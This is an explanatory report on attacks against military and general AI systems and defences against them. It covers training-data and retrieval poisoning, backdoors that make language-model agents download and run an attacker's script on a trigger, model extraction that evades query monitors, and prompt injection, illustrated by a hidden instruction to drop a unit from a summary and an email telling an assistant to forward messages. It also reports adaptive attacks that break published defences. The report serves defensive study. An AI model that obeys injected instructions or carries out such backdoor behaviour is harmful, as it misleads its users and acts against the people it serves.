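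An attacker can also poison training data without touching a computer. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives the example of an army that paints red stars on vehicles it expects the other side to watch in peacetime. The other side's model learns that enemy armoured vehicles have red stars. In wartime, the army leaves the stars off its own vehicles, and it can paint them on civilian ones so that the model classifies civilians as combatants. Every picture in the training set is genuine and correctly labelled, so a check for tampered files would find nothing. The trick works only if the star is the easiest cue for the model. Adding pictures of the same vehicles from other places and years would weaken it.

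Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that adapts a general model to a particular job, such as turning a public object detector into one for military vehicles. Developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully than the data for earlier training, so an attacker who wants to poison it generally needs an insider or has to be one of the contractors who supply it.

Attackers can target decision-support tools without tampering with a model's training. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches a database for the best-matching documents and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The survey cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents per question. Five can be enough, even in a database of millions, because the search picks out only a handful of documents and the planted ones have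 to outrank the true ones for only a single question. The attack takes effect as soon as someone asks that question. It is also easier to undo than training-data poisoning, since deleting the false documents restores the right answer, whereas a poisoned training set may mean training the model again. Documents can also carry hidden instructions, a separate problem called prompt injection.

An intruder inside the network could edit the records. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has described protecting databases and intelligence systems from future hostile AI agents that alter information unnoticed as a key challenge for the Pentagon, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026). Such break-ins do seem to happen. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, wrote in December about a reported data breach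 of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. A data breach does not show that anyone altered a record, because an intruder may gain permission to read a database but not to change it.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

In November 2026 Bresnick and Probasco argued that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could also profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They say armed forces and intelligence agencies are building such analysis into both tactical and strategic decisions. Once a staff relies on it, an enemy can influence the staff's decisions by corrupting the data.

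A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), distinguishes data poisoning from older kinds of deception such as propaganda and deepfakes, which work only on people who see them. Poisoned data can reach people who never see the original falsehood, because a search tool or decision-support system has already absorbed it, so an officer who would have distrusted the source has no chance to do so.

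Some American writers want their own side to use data poisoning. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses covert ways to make an adversary's AI less reliable, and warns that the United States must expect the same in return. In one of its examples, a reconnaissance model trained on contaminated terrain data misreads tactical features of the battlefield.

Poisoning may be an unreliable weapon because the attacker cannot easily confine it. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* points out that military and civilian organisations share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system can end up in civilian infrastructure or humanitarian work. It could also reach the attacker's own models if they draw on the same public sources.

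The attacker also cannot easily confirm that poisoned training data has worked. The target's developers may never have collected the data, or they may have filtered it out or replaced the model since. Few commanders would plan an operation around an effect that nobody can verify beforehand. Poisoning looks more workable against live databases, where a few documents can change the answer to a chosen question within hours. It also suits an attacker who only wants to make staffs distrust their own tools, since even a rumour of poisoning may do that.

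### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor pairs a trigger, such as a symbol on a vehicle or a phrase in a document, with a target behaviour chosen by the attacker. Write t(x) for an input x with the trigger added and y* for the answer the attacker wants. Training on a poisoned dataset lowers the sum of two errors:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(t(xⱼ); w), y*).

The first sum covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones. Because the inputs differ, fitting one set hardly interferes with fitting the other, and a model with enough weights can fit both.

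Developers normally test a model on ordinary inputs. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

A = (1 − q) · A_clean + q · A_triggered.

If no test image carries the trigger, q is zero and the backdoor has no effect on the score. If one image in a test set of 10,000 carried it, the score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) demonstrated a hidden backdoor in language models that were trained from scratch and turned into agents able to run commands on a computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 percent of the initial training text, and all later training data was clean. The poison was meant to make the models respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged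 58.5 percent and the clean version 58.3 percent. On ordinary command-line tasks, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced it in 51 percent of single attempts, and on 93 percent of prompts it did so at least once in 32 attempts.

The trigger in that experiment was any file path containing a particular company's name. The victim's own request supplied the trigger, so the attacker did not have to insert anything at the moment of attack. The name of a unit or a base might work the same way in a military system, although nobody has published a test of that.

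Poisoning without a trigger is easier to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of a language model's training text and measured the damage to its performance on clean text. They used perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text: a perplexity of 50 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely pieces. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

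Δ(ε) ≈ C · εᵃ.

Under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show in a simplified model that rare but informative training examples can push the exponent below 2, which makes small doses more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. But all this damage appears on clean text, so a developer can measure it by comparison with a clean model.

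### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would take more documents to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

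The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained genuine text, then the trigger, then random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could explain why the attack still worked when the poisoned text was more diluted.

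The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack worked still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A small, carefully assembled military dataset is therefore not much harder to poison than a large one, if the attacker can get examples into it.

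Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents can make a military assistant steal data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones.

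The closest follow-up, by Hu and colleagues, suggests that training an agent to take a harmful action requires far more poisoned data. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents each, on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the published poisoning rates imply about 200 tokens per document, against 1,680 in the earlier study. A run with 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, is a better match. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent from that run produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of prompts. With about 500,000 documents, the figure for that trigger rose to 20 percent.

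The 250-document result holds for a simple behaviour in a model just after its first training, and nobody has reproduced it for an action that must survive a full training process. That may change with larger models. With the file-path trigger and 0.1 percent poison, the average success rate rose from 13 percent in the smallest of Hu and colleagues' models to 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest. But the middle model's three runs ranged from 24 to 84 percent, so chance plays a large part at these sizes.

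The documents also have to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages in a large public web archive. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the comments that they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the filters developers use to clean web text. The chance for an arbitrary page is the product:

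0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work, because the text that crawlers collect does not include their main content.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The bias was clear after the first training but faded during later instruction training, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one about eleven times its size kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. A likely reason is that instruction training covers ordinary conversation, which can weaken a general bias, but never includes a backdoor's trigger. If so, a slanted opinion in public text is less dangerous to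 a well-trained military assistant than a backdoor with a specific trigger.

### A test on military vehicles

Language models have received most of the recent attention, but an army also needs to know whether someone can poison its target recognition. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this in *AutoDetect*. They had no suitable military dataset, so they built one from public sources, with 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects, each a civilian car, a military truck or a tank.

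Their attack modified a published method called BadDet. They blended a small coloured square into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". The model was supposed to learn that the square means "truck", so that an enemy could later use it to disguise a tank. The false labels are meant to create the weakness that the square exploits, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit one the model already has.

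The attack worked poorly. Liezenga and colleagues tested it on two versions of the YOLO object detector, measuring how often images with the trigger led to the false label. With 20 percent of the training images poisoned, the rate never exceeded 10 percent. With 30 percent poisoned, it ranged from 17 to 39 percent, depending on the detector and the size of the square. The highest rate, 52 percent, required poisoning 40 percent of the images. At that level, the detector's F1 score on clean images, which reflects both missed and false identifications, fell from 94 to 72, so its owners would probably have noticed.

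The attack may be even less effective than these figures suggest. The detectors often mislabelled clean images as trucks at least as frequently as triggered ones, so the damage may have come mostly from the many wrong labels rather than the square. Liezenga and colleagues reach much the same view and call such attacks on object detectors underdeveloped. They also warn that subtler methods, which need less poisoned data and leave the labels correct, already work on simple image classifiers and may spread to detectors.

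Their defence, AutoDetect, looks for the squares before training starts. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder has learned from ordinary photographs, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. The software measures the rebuilding error e at every pixel, averages it over each square region S of the image, and gives the image the score of its worst region:

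s(x) = max over S of (1/|S|) Σ e(p), summed over the pixels p in S.

It flags the image if this score is higher than, for example, 95 percent of the region scores from a set of known clean images. For the military data, 99 clean images were enough to set the threshold.

The next table compares AutoDetect with three other methods. Each value is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen poisoned image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. COCO and VOC2007 are standard collections of everyday photographs.

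| Method | Military vehicles | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD (finds and removes patches) | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM (finds defects in factory products) | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE (analyses the detector's responses) | not tested | 0.924 | 0.939 |

Liezenga and colleagues took the TRACE values from its developers' publication, so the small lead over TRACE is less certain than the other leads.

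High scores in this test do not guarantee that the method would be practical to use, because half the test images contained a square and a real collection might contain far fewer poisoned images. Suppose a collection has 100,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 95 poisoned images and about 5,000 clean ones. A developer who only wants a safe training set could discard all the flagged images and lose little. But for an intelligence officer who wants to know whether the enemy has tampered with the data, 98 percent of the alarms would be false.

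AutoDetect's weakness on small squares is more serious. With its standard settings, it scored 0.503 on squares of 10 by 10 pixels, about the same as guessing, and searching for that exact size raised the score only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small squares can poison a model effectively, but in their own attacks on the newer YOLO detector, the 10-pixel square had the highest success rate at 30 percent poisoning (39 percent). This does not prove that small squares are dangerous, because it is unclear what caused the false labels, but it is a reason not to dismiss them.

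Most of the photographs were taken from ground level, whereas drones film from above. The study inserted every square digitally, so its results cannot predict how a painted symbol would work in the field. It also did not measure whether removing the flagged images produces a detector that works properly, which a user would most want to know.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction turns a black-box target into something close to a white-box one. A recognition model divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is called the decision boundary. Each query shows which side of the boundary an input lies on. If one picture gives "truck" and another gives "car", the label must change somewhere between them. Testing the midpoint halves the range where the change could be, so ten such queries narrow it to about a thousandth of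 the original.

Real boundaries curve through thousands of dimensions, and tracing them point by point would take far too long. An attacker instead collects many queries q₁, q₂, … with the target's answers and trains a substitute g, with its own weights v, to give the same answers:

minimise over v: Σᵢ L(g(qᵢ; v), f(qᵢ; w)).

An attacker who trains a copy of the target model on its answers never sees the target's weights but knows every detail of the copy's, so they can develop attacks on the copy and then use them against the target. In RAND's tests, substitutes built without any queries worked nearly as well as white-box access, and a copy trained on the target's own answers should match it more closely. The attacker also rehearses entirely on their own computers, where the defenders cannot observe them.

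Most defences watch for suspicious series of queries. PRADA, a well-known example, examines the spacing between a client's successive queries and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from the bell curve typical of ordinary use. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested an attacker with up to 400 client accounts, which took turns sending a total of 2,500 queries. Their version of PRADA needs at least 50 queries from a client before judging it, so it could not judge any client when all 400 were used, because each sent only six or seven.

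| Attack and defence | Alarms that were correct | Attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|
| One client; defence judges each client separately | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients; defence judges each separately | none | 0% |
| 400 clients; defence judges all queries together | 100% | 83.1% |
| 400 clients, 99% harmless queries mixed in; defence judges all together | 1.0% | 99.3% |

The 99.3 percent in the last row means very little. Attack queries made up about 1 percent of the traffic, and about 1 percent of alarms were correct, which is what a defender would get by flagging almost everything.

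However, hiding attack queries among harmless ones forces the attacker to send far more queries. If 99 percent of the traffic is harmless, 2,500 attack queries require about 250,000 queries in total, or 625 per client. A limit of 50 queries per client per day would stretch the attack over nearly two weeks, whereas without the harmless traffic it would fit into a single day. Judging all queries together and limiting each account therefore work better in combination than either does alone, although busy legitimate users may also reach the limit.

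Schwarzer and colleagues tested the defence on a small model that reads handwritten digits, and they report how well the defence detected the theft but not how good the stolen copies were. A modern target-recognition model would probably take many more queries to copy. Accounts are also harder to get on a classified network, where each should belong to a vetted person, than on a public service. An alliance's shared networks fall between the two, and a single compromised server there may be able to send queries under many identities.

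Two other routes avoid such monitoring. An enemy who recovers a working drone can query its model without limit, even if encryption protects the weights, because no defender receives the queries. Elbaum (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries also do not have to breach Pentagon systems when they can distil the public AI models beneath them, which means training their own model on the public models' answers. The copy would lack the military's fine-tuning and data, but it would still be useful for practising attacks.

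### Signatures, records and searches

Much of the protection against poisoning and tampering is ordinary good practice. A developer can keep a provenance record of where each item of data came from and who has changed it, along with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file does. Checking hashes at download defeats the $60 attack on image collections, provided the collection's publisher recorded the hashes before the attacker changed the pictures. After an incident, developers can also use provenance records to find every model that learned from a source they no longer trust. But they cannot tell from these records that a source was false from the start, so they would not detect the photographs of red stars this way, even if the records were stored on a blockchain.

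Signing extends the same idea to model weights. The developer computes a hash of the finished model file and signs it with a secret key, and each unit checks the signature before loading the model. This check detects whether someone has swapped or edited the file in a shared catalogue or on a disk being carried into an isolated network. The signature shows who released the file, but a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data will still pass the check if the developer signed it. A thief who obtains the signing key can also make a malicious file look genuine.

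Filtering removes suspicious items before training. Its value is easy to overrate, because the attacker can send more. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n in the training set must submit

n / (1 − r).

A filter that catches 90 percent of the poison makes the attack ten times as much work, and one that catches 99.9 percent makes it a thousand times as much. Existing web filters discard most pages, but they judge general quality rather than detecting poison. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, they passed 7.2 percent of pages with natural comments and 5.5 percent of pages with planted ones. Rewriting web text with another model before training worked better against crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived it. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the backdoor's rule in plain prose planted it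 more effectively than imitation conversations did. Plain prose is also harder for filters to recognise.

Trigger search examines the finished model. For each label y, engineers look for the smallest change d that makes the model answer y on nearly any input:

minimise the size of d, subject to f(xᵢ + d; w) = y for most xᵢ.

If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, a planted trigger may be the reason. This test can work for an image classifier with a few labels and a small, fixed trigger. A language model is much harder to search. The models of Hu and colleagues had a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. Methods that follow the model's internal calculations avoid trying every string, but the engineers also don't know which behaviour to look for. If the trigger were an ordinary file path, they might not recognise it even if the search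 found it.

Vetting the people and companies that supply an AI system can keep a hostile contractor away from the fine-tuning data, and a buyer can require suppliers to document their sources and report security breaches. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends that armed forces develop acquisition standards for how reliable these tools are and how easily users can monitor them. Vetting is less useful when an honest supplier has unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages.

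None of these measures guarantees clean data, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to defend by checking what an agent does. Software or a person can stop a dangerous command before it runs, whatever triggered it. Checking the output of a target-recognition model is not enough, because an incorrect "truck" label looks the same as a correct one. The defender needs other evidence about the object.

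### Public evidence of attacks

None of these studies and commentaries documents a confirmed poisoning, backdoor or extraction attack on a fielded military AI system. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems.

The nearest example to a real poisoning campaign involves public information. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* describes a Russian disinformation network that published more than six million coordinated articles in one year, and argues that AI models can mistake such repetition for credibility. These articles could affect a military assistant that was trained on the open web or searches it. They are not evidence that anyone has corrupted a targeting database or a drone's recognition model.

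The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor does nothing visible until someone uses the trigger, and a copied model stays with the attacker, where the victim cannot see it. Armed forces would also have good reason to keep a discovery secret, because announcing it would tell the enemy that the attack had worked.

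## Manipulating language models and AI agents

An enemy who cannot tamper with a language model's training data or weights may still be able to attack it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the model reads. This is a particular concern for intelligence staffs, because much of their work is collecting documents, messages and web pages that the enemy wrote.

### One stream of text

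A language model has a single input. Before each answer, software joins several texts into one sequence of tokens: the operator's standing instructions s, the user's request u, and any documents d that the software has fetched. With the plus sign meaning "joined end to end", the input is

x = s + u + d,

and the model computes the probability of each possible next token from the whole of x. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to obey s and u rather than sentences in d. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the preference for s and u is only a tendency that the model learned from examples. No rule in the software stops a sentence in d from influencing the answer. It has to influence the answer, because the user wants to know what the documents contain.

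Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending their own commands separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never runs the text as a command. This fix doesn't work for an ordinary language model because a single network interprets both instructions and data.

More training helps models tell instructions from data, but it can't separate the two completely, because what counts as an instruction depends on what the user wants. A battalion must follow an order from headquarters, but an analyst summarising that order treats it as data. A clerk who asks an AI assistant to complete a form, however, wants it to follow the form's directions.

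*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to defeat the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as a third party's attempt to turn the system away from the intent of its user. On a classified network, a jailbreaker needs an account, and the logs should show whose it was, while someone who injects a prompt only needs to write something the system will later read. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also helps less against injection, because the hidden instruction may ask for something that looks harmless, such as leaving a line out of a summary.

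### A summary with a missing unit

Summaries are a likely place for manipulation. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) concluded in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* that the ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many military applications. The Microsoft assistant they tried performed well on a handbook and a mission report.

A planner might ask such an assistant which enemy units are near a river, and the software might find five reports. Two mention an engineer company with bridging equipment, and others mention a tank company and an artillery battery. The fifth is an intercepted fuel list. The enemy expected somebody to intercept it and added an instruction, in print too faint for a person to notice, for any software that summarises the document to leave out the engineers.

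If the attack works, the planner sees a short, well-written paragraph about a tank company and an artillery battery, with positions, dates and references to the reports. Every statement in it is true, but the hidden instruction has kept two true reports out of it, so the planner concludes that the enemy has no means of crossing the river. A false report in the database would instead have given the planner one more claim to weigh against the others.

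The staff could have checked at four points:

- When the document arrives, software can compare the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page. This would have exposed the faint print, but not an instruction in plain sight on page 40.
- Before the model reads the document, a detector can look for sentences that resemble instructions. It may miss a well-disguised one, and real military documents are full of orders.
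- During summarising, the software can give the model one report at a time, have it list the units in that report, and let an ordinary program merge the lists. The fuel list could then corrupt only its own entry, and the engineers would stay in the summary.
- Afterwards, a simple program can search all five reports for names from a list of known enemy units and show the planner any that the summary lacks. This would have caught the omission, since both reports name the engineers.

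The last check works well for questions that need a complete answer. If the planner had asked for the three most important developments of the week, the summary would rightly omit dozens of units, and the list of missing names would be too long to be useful.

Asking the assistant again is a poor check. Johansson and Riihonen got different answers to the same questions on different days for no apparent reason, so if a unit appears in one summary but not the next, the cause may only be the model's ordinary inconsistency.

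### Tools, memory and messages

The danger grows if the assistant can send messages, edit a database or give a drone a new search area, because the hidden sentence can then cause an action before anyone reads a summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells an assistant to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. In Anthropic's view, any agent that can read private data and act for its user is exposed to this kind of attack.

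Network-defence agents fit that description, and the logs they read contain text that an intruder can choose, such as file names and user names.

Memory makes an injection last longer. Many agents save notes for later tasks, and if the hidden instruction gets into the notes, the agent will read it again in sessions unrelated to the original document. Someone then has to delete both the document and the note, which may look like any other.

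When one agent passes text to another, the evidence of where the text came from can be lost. Suppose one agent reads captured documents but has no tools, while a second has tools but never sees the documents. An instruction hidden in a document can still reach the second agent if the first copies it into its report. It then arrives as a message from a trusted agent, and a filter that inspects only outside documents won't catch it. To prevent this, the software would have to keep marking the text as untrusted through every copy and summary.

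### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, researchers had published many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, often reporting attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested these defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of the defences with methods adapted to each one.

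Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored how close each came to success and used the scores to write better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the candidates, and its weights changed as it learned what worked. Another version produced new candidates from the best earlier ones. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

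| Type of defence | Idea | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark which text to trust, repeat the user's request, or add a protective prompt | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% against RPO |
| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign; 100% against Circuit Breakers; success in every case tested against StruQ |
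| Filtering | Use a separate detector to block suspicious text | Above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Run a hidden test that an injection would disturb | Up to 95% against MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported that attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time with a fixed set of injections. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96 percent in the same kind of agent task. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

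Filters failed partly because many of the successful attack texts resembled routine office notes about a policy or a required step. A detector strict enough to block them would also have blocked many genuine notes. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem.

Attacks designed against a known defence are the fair test because the defence is already fixed when the enemy meets it. Let S(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. The defender needs to know the worst case,

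max S(a, D) over all attacks a that the enemy could find.

A fixed benchmark measures the average of S over a list of old attacks. That average cannot exceed the worst case and may be far below it, especially if the developers built D with those attacks in mind.

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works and lacks only the key. Armies have good reason to do the same, since contractors know the design and the enemy may capture equipment. Secrecy helped little in the MELON results, where the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. RAND's image classifiers had gained a similarly modest benefit from secrecy.

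Adaptive tests give the attacker many attempts and show the result of each, but an enemy who plants a document for a classified system to find may have only one attempt and never learn what happened. These limits lower the risk, but perhaps not by much when the system runs a commercial model, because the enemy can practise on the public version and plant only the text that worked best. Adaptive tests are better evidence of whether a defence can withstand a capable enemy than of how often attacks will succeed in the field.

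Good results against automated attacks can make a defence look more secure than it is. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke all of them.

### Injection rates in 2026

Prompt injection has become much harder since then, at least with known attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, did far better on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1 percent after one attempt, 0.7 percent after ten and 1.0 percent after 15.

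Models differ widely in how many attacks they allow. The best model from another company allowed 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most allowed between 24 and 53 percent. The Pentagon has eight AI vendors on its classified networks, so a planted document that fails in one office could succeed in another.

Good scores on fixed benchmarks can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 percent against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The same model's rate was 4.8 percent in the September system card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and removed some older models from the comparison.

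A tiny rate can still matter to an army that reads a great deal of enemy text. In the Gray Swan test, 5 of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or about 0.07 percent. If the enemy plants n documents, the model reads them all and each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.0007 probability of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 50 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that an attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, success would have been almost certain within 25 tries, but the rate after 200 was 78.6 percent. In some situations, the attack evidently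 fails however often it is repeated, since all 200 attempts on the same model failed in a restricted coding environment.

Adaptive attackers succeeded much more often than the attacks in the fixed benchmark. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks risky actions.

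| Test | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 2.1% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer, adaptive attacker | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 2.6% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Anthropic calls the coding tests deliberately permissive because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. The number of fully protected scenarios matters more against a patient enemy who needs only one success.

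Most of the successful attacks resulted from a safeguard against a different danger. When a classifier suspects that a request could help with hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it passed on about 64 percent of requests. When no probes were used, every successful attack came through the older model, which implies that the attacker succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of the requests passed to it. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and no attack on it succeeded. This is encouraging, but the diverted requests may have contained the most dangerous attacks, and nobody knows how the newer model would have handled them. An army could create the same weakness by switching to a backup model when the main one is busy or unavailable.

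The perfect browser score also needs careful interpretation, because the attackers did not adapt to the combination of probes and action classifier that stopped them. Professional testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and the evaluators then applied them to newer models. The evaluation therefore resembles the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 2.7 percent on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed.

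Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. But none of the published figures come from a military system, where the vendor's usual safeguards may be absent or different. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

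Even if some injections will always succeed, engineers can limit the harm they do. The simplest way is to give an agent only the tools it needs for the task. An assistant that summarises captured documents doesn't need to send email, and without that ability it can't forward anything, even if a document contains an instruction to do so. If a task requires a dangerous tool, the software can restrict its use, for instance by allowing messages only to addresses within the unit.

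Debenedetti and colleagues went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by separating planning from reading. Suppose a military planner asks an agent to list the units in the latest reports and send the list to a particular major.

1. One model sees only the planner's request. It writes a short program: fetch the reports, extract the units, send the list to the major.
2. A second model reads the reports and extracts the units. It has no tools and can only return a value to the program.
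3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before every use of a tool, it checks a rule, such as whether material from a classified report may go to this recipient.

A hidden instruction in a report can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given the report. This protection works even if no model detects the attack, but it depends on sensible rules and on the planner's request being genuine.

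With these guarantees, the system completed 77 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The design suits routine jobs better than open-ended ones. An agent investigating a break-in, for example, has to decide its next step from what it finds in the logs, so its plan depends on text that the intruder may have written.

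Privilege limits also do little to protect the planner at the river. The second model could still leave out the engineer company, and the program would send the incomplete list to the right person. These designs prevent unauthorised actions, but they can't guarantee that a permitted summary is complete. Extracting information from one report at a time limits the damage, but catching any remaining omissions depends on whoever reads the result.

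### Whether a human reviewer would notice

A human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output or approves the action, is a commonly proposed safeguard against manipulated answers, but human review works better against some attacks than others. A person who looks at a picture of a striped truck sees a truck, even if the model misclassifies it. A fluent summary that omits a unit is harder to catch, because it looks like any other summary and the evidence of the omission is in documents that the reviewer has not opened.

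Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, suggest that people often miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some alone and others with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3 percent of the same events. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

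The missed events resemble the missing engineers, since in both cases the machine gives no warning and the person has no particular reason to look further. The planner is worse off in one respect, because he or she would have to open the original reports, while the students could see the correct readings on their screens. However, the students were not trained officers, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

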